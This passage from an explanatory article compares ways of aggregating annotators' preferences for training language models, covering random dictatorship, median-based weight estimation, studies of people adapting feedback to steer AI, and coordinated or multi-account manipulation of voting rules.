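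- **Trolley problems:** participants in the Moral Machine, an online experiment, chose which of two groups to save. The groups contained up to 20 types of character.

The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices and compared random dictatorship, with equal chances for everyone, to the highest possible total. The majority margin in the next table is the average gap between the shares of people who favoured each option. The last column shows how often the estimated weights predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

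| Choices | Majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Random dictatorship lost more welfare where people disagreed more. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because guessing would predict half the choices correctly. Poorly estimated weights can look like disagreement, which inflates the measured loss. The benchmark also rests on the assumption that people who choose consistently care more, which may be wrong.

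Three ways of choosing language-model responses (maximizing total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship) all left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Setting a floor on each annotator's welfare prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of annotators. When people's choices were close to deterministic, random dictatorship gave the most equal welfare in all four datasets.

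Wojtowicz and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on utilities being linear in the original features. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. If the true utilities included these squared features, a developer who assumed linear utilities would lose about 1 per cent of welfare in kidney allocation, and at most 4 per cent in any dataset. Because the data came from ordinary surveys and annotation, these tests measure the welfare lost by using strategyproof rules, not how much manipulation the rules would prevent.

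### Taking the median of the estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues deal with an earlier stage, in which the developer has to learn people's weights from noisy comparisons that may be dishonest. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Because the estimates are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
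3. Choose the policy whose worst result across that range is best.

The median resists exaggeration. If three annotators give a feature weights of −1, 0.5 and 2, raising the 2 to 200 changes the average enormously and the median not at all. With $d$ features, $k$ annotators and $n$ comparisons per annotator, the guarantees are, ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{welfare shortfall} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

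Here $\kappa$ is small if an annotator's comparisons are informative about every possible policy, and $\kappa^{*}$ is small if all the annotators' comparisons are informative about the best policy. If the number of annotators doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the last term from growing.

Both guarantees assume that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. If so, an annotator who wants more of a feature has no reason to claim otherwise. The parallelogram in the example breaks this assumption, because the assistant can reach the highest helpfulness only by giving up safety.

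The proof of the welfare guarantee also assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows, which is true of symmetric populations but not in general. If 70 per cent of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 30 per cent give it a weight of 4, the average is 0.5 but the median stays at −1, however many people we ask. The method would then reduce the feature when increasing it would raise average welfare, harming a minority with strong preferences.

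### Do annotators manipulate?

False rankings are probably not a major worry, because they help only if the annotator can guess which options are close to winning. Annotators see a few answers at a time and do not know how others have voted or how the developer will combine the labels. One person among thousands also has little influence. Exaggeration is a greater concern because, under noisy RLHF, annotators gain from always choosing the answer they prefer, whatever anyone else does.

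In the worst case, a single annotator who misreports their preferences can also destroy almost all of the others' welfare under a method that maximises the sum of the learned rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which the annotator claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about but that comes with the answer this annotator slightly prefers.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. When people knew that an AI would learn from their choices, they changed those choices to instil the behaviour they wanted in it. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers'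 university, WashU.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player. Participants told that its algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it tracked listening time. Nearly half of all participants said that in everyday life they adapted their behaviour to steer recommendations, and some ignored content they enjoyed to avoid being shown too much of it.

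Neither study shows annotators manipulating a deployed language model. The music listeners had a stronger motive than a contractor has, because they were shaping their own recommendations. Clicking "like" more often can also be an honest way to communicate. But the studies make it hard to assume that people's feedback doesn't depend on how they think a developer will use it.

Organised groups are a more serious concern, especially when feedback comes from the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that developers cannot rely on contracts or test questions when their annotators are anonymous users. It proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and treating a preference for the stronger model's answers as a sign of reliable feedback. This could filter out careless users, but an organised group could pass the test and still push its view on the topics it cares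 about.

Strategyproof rules do not solve this problem, because they only stop individuals from gaining by misreporting on their own. Suppose Ann gains 5 if the model picks the first option on request A and loses 1 if it picks the first option on request B, while Ben's interests are the reverse. If a third voter opposes the first option on both requests, the first option loses both majority votes. But if Ann and Ben agree to vote for it on both requests, it wins and each gains 4 overall. The same trade works under random dictatorship. These rules are also not false-name-proof. If each account has an equal chance of being drawn, one person with fifty accounts has as much influence as fifty people with one account each.
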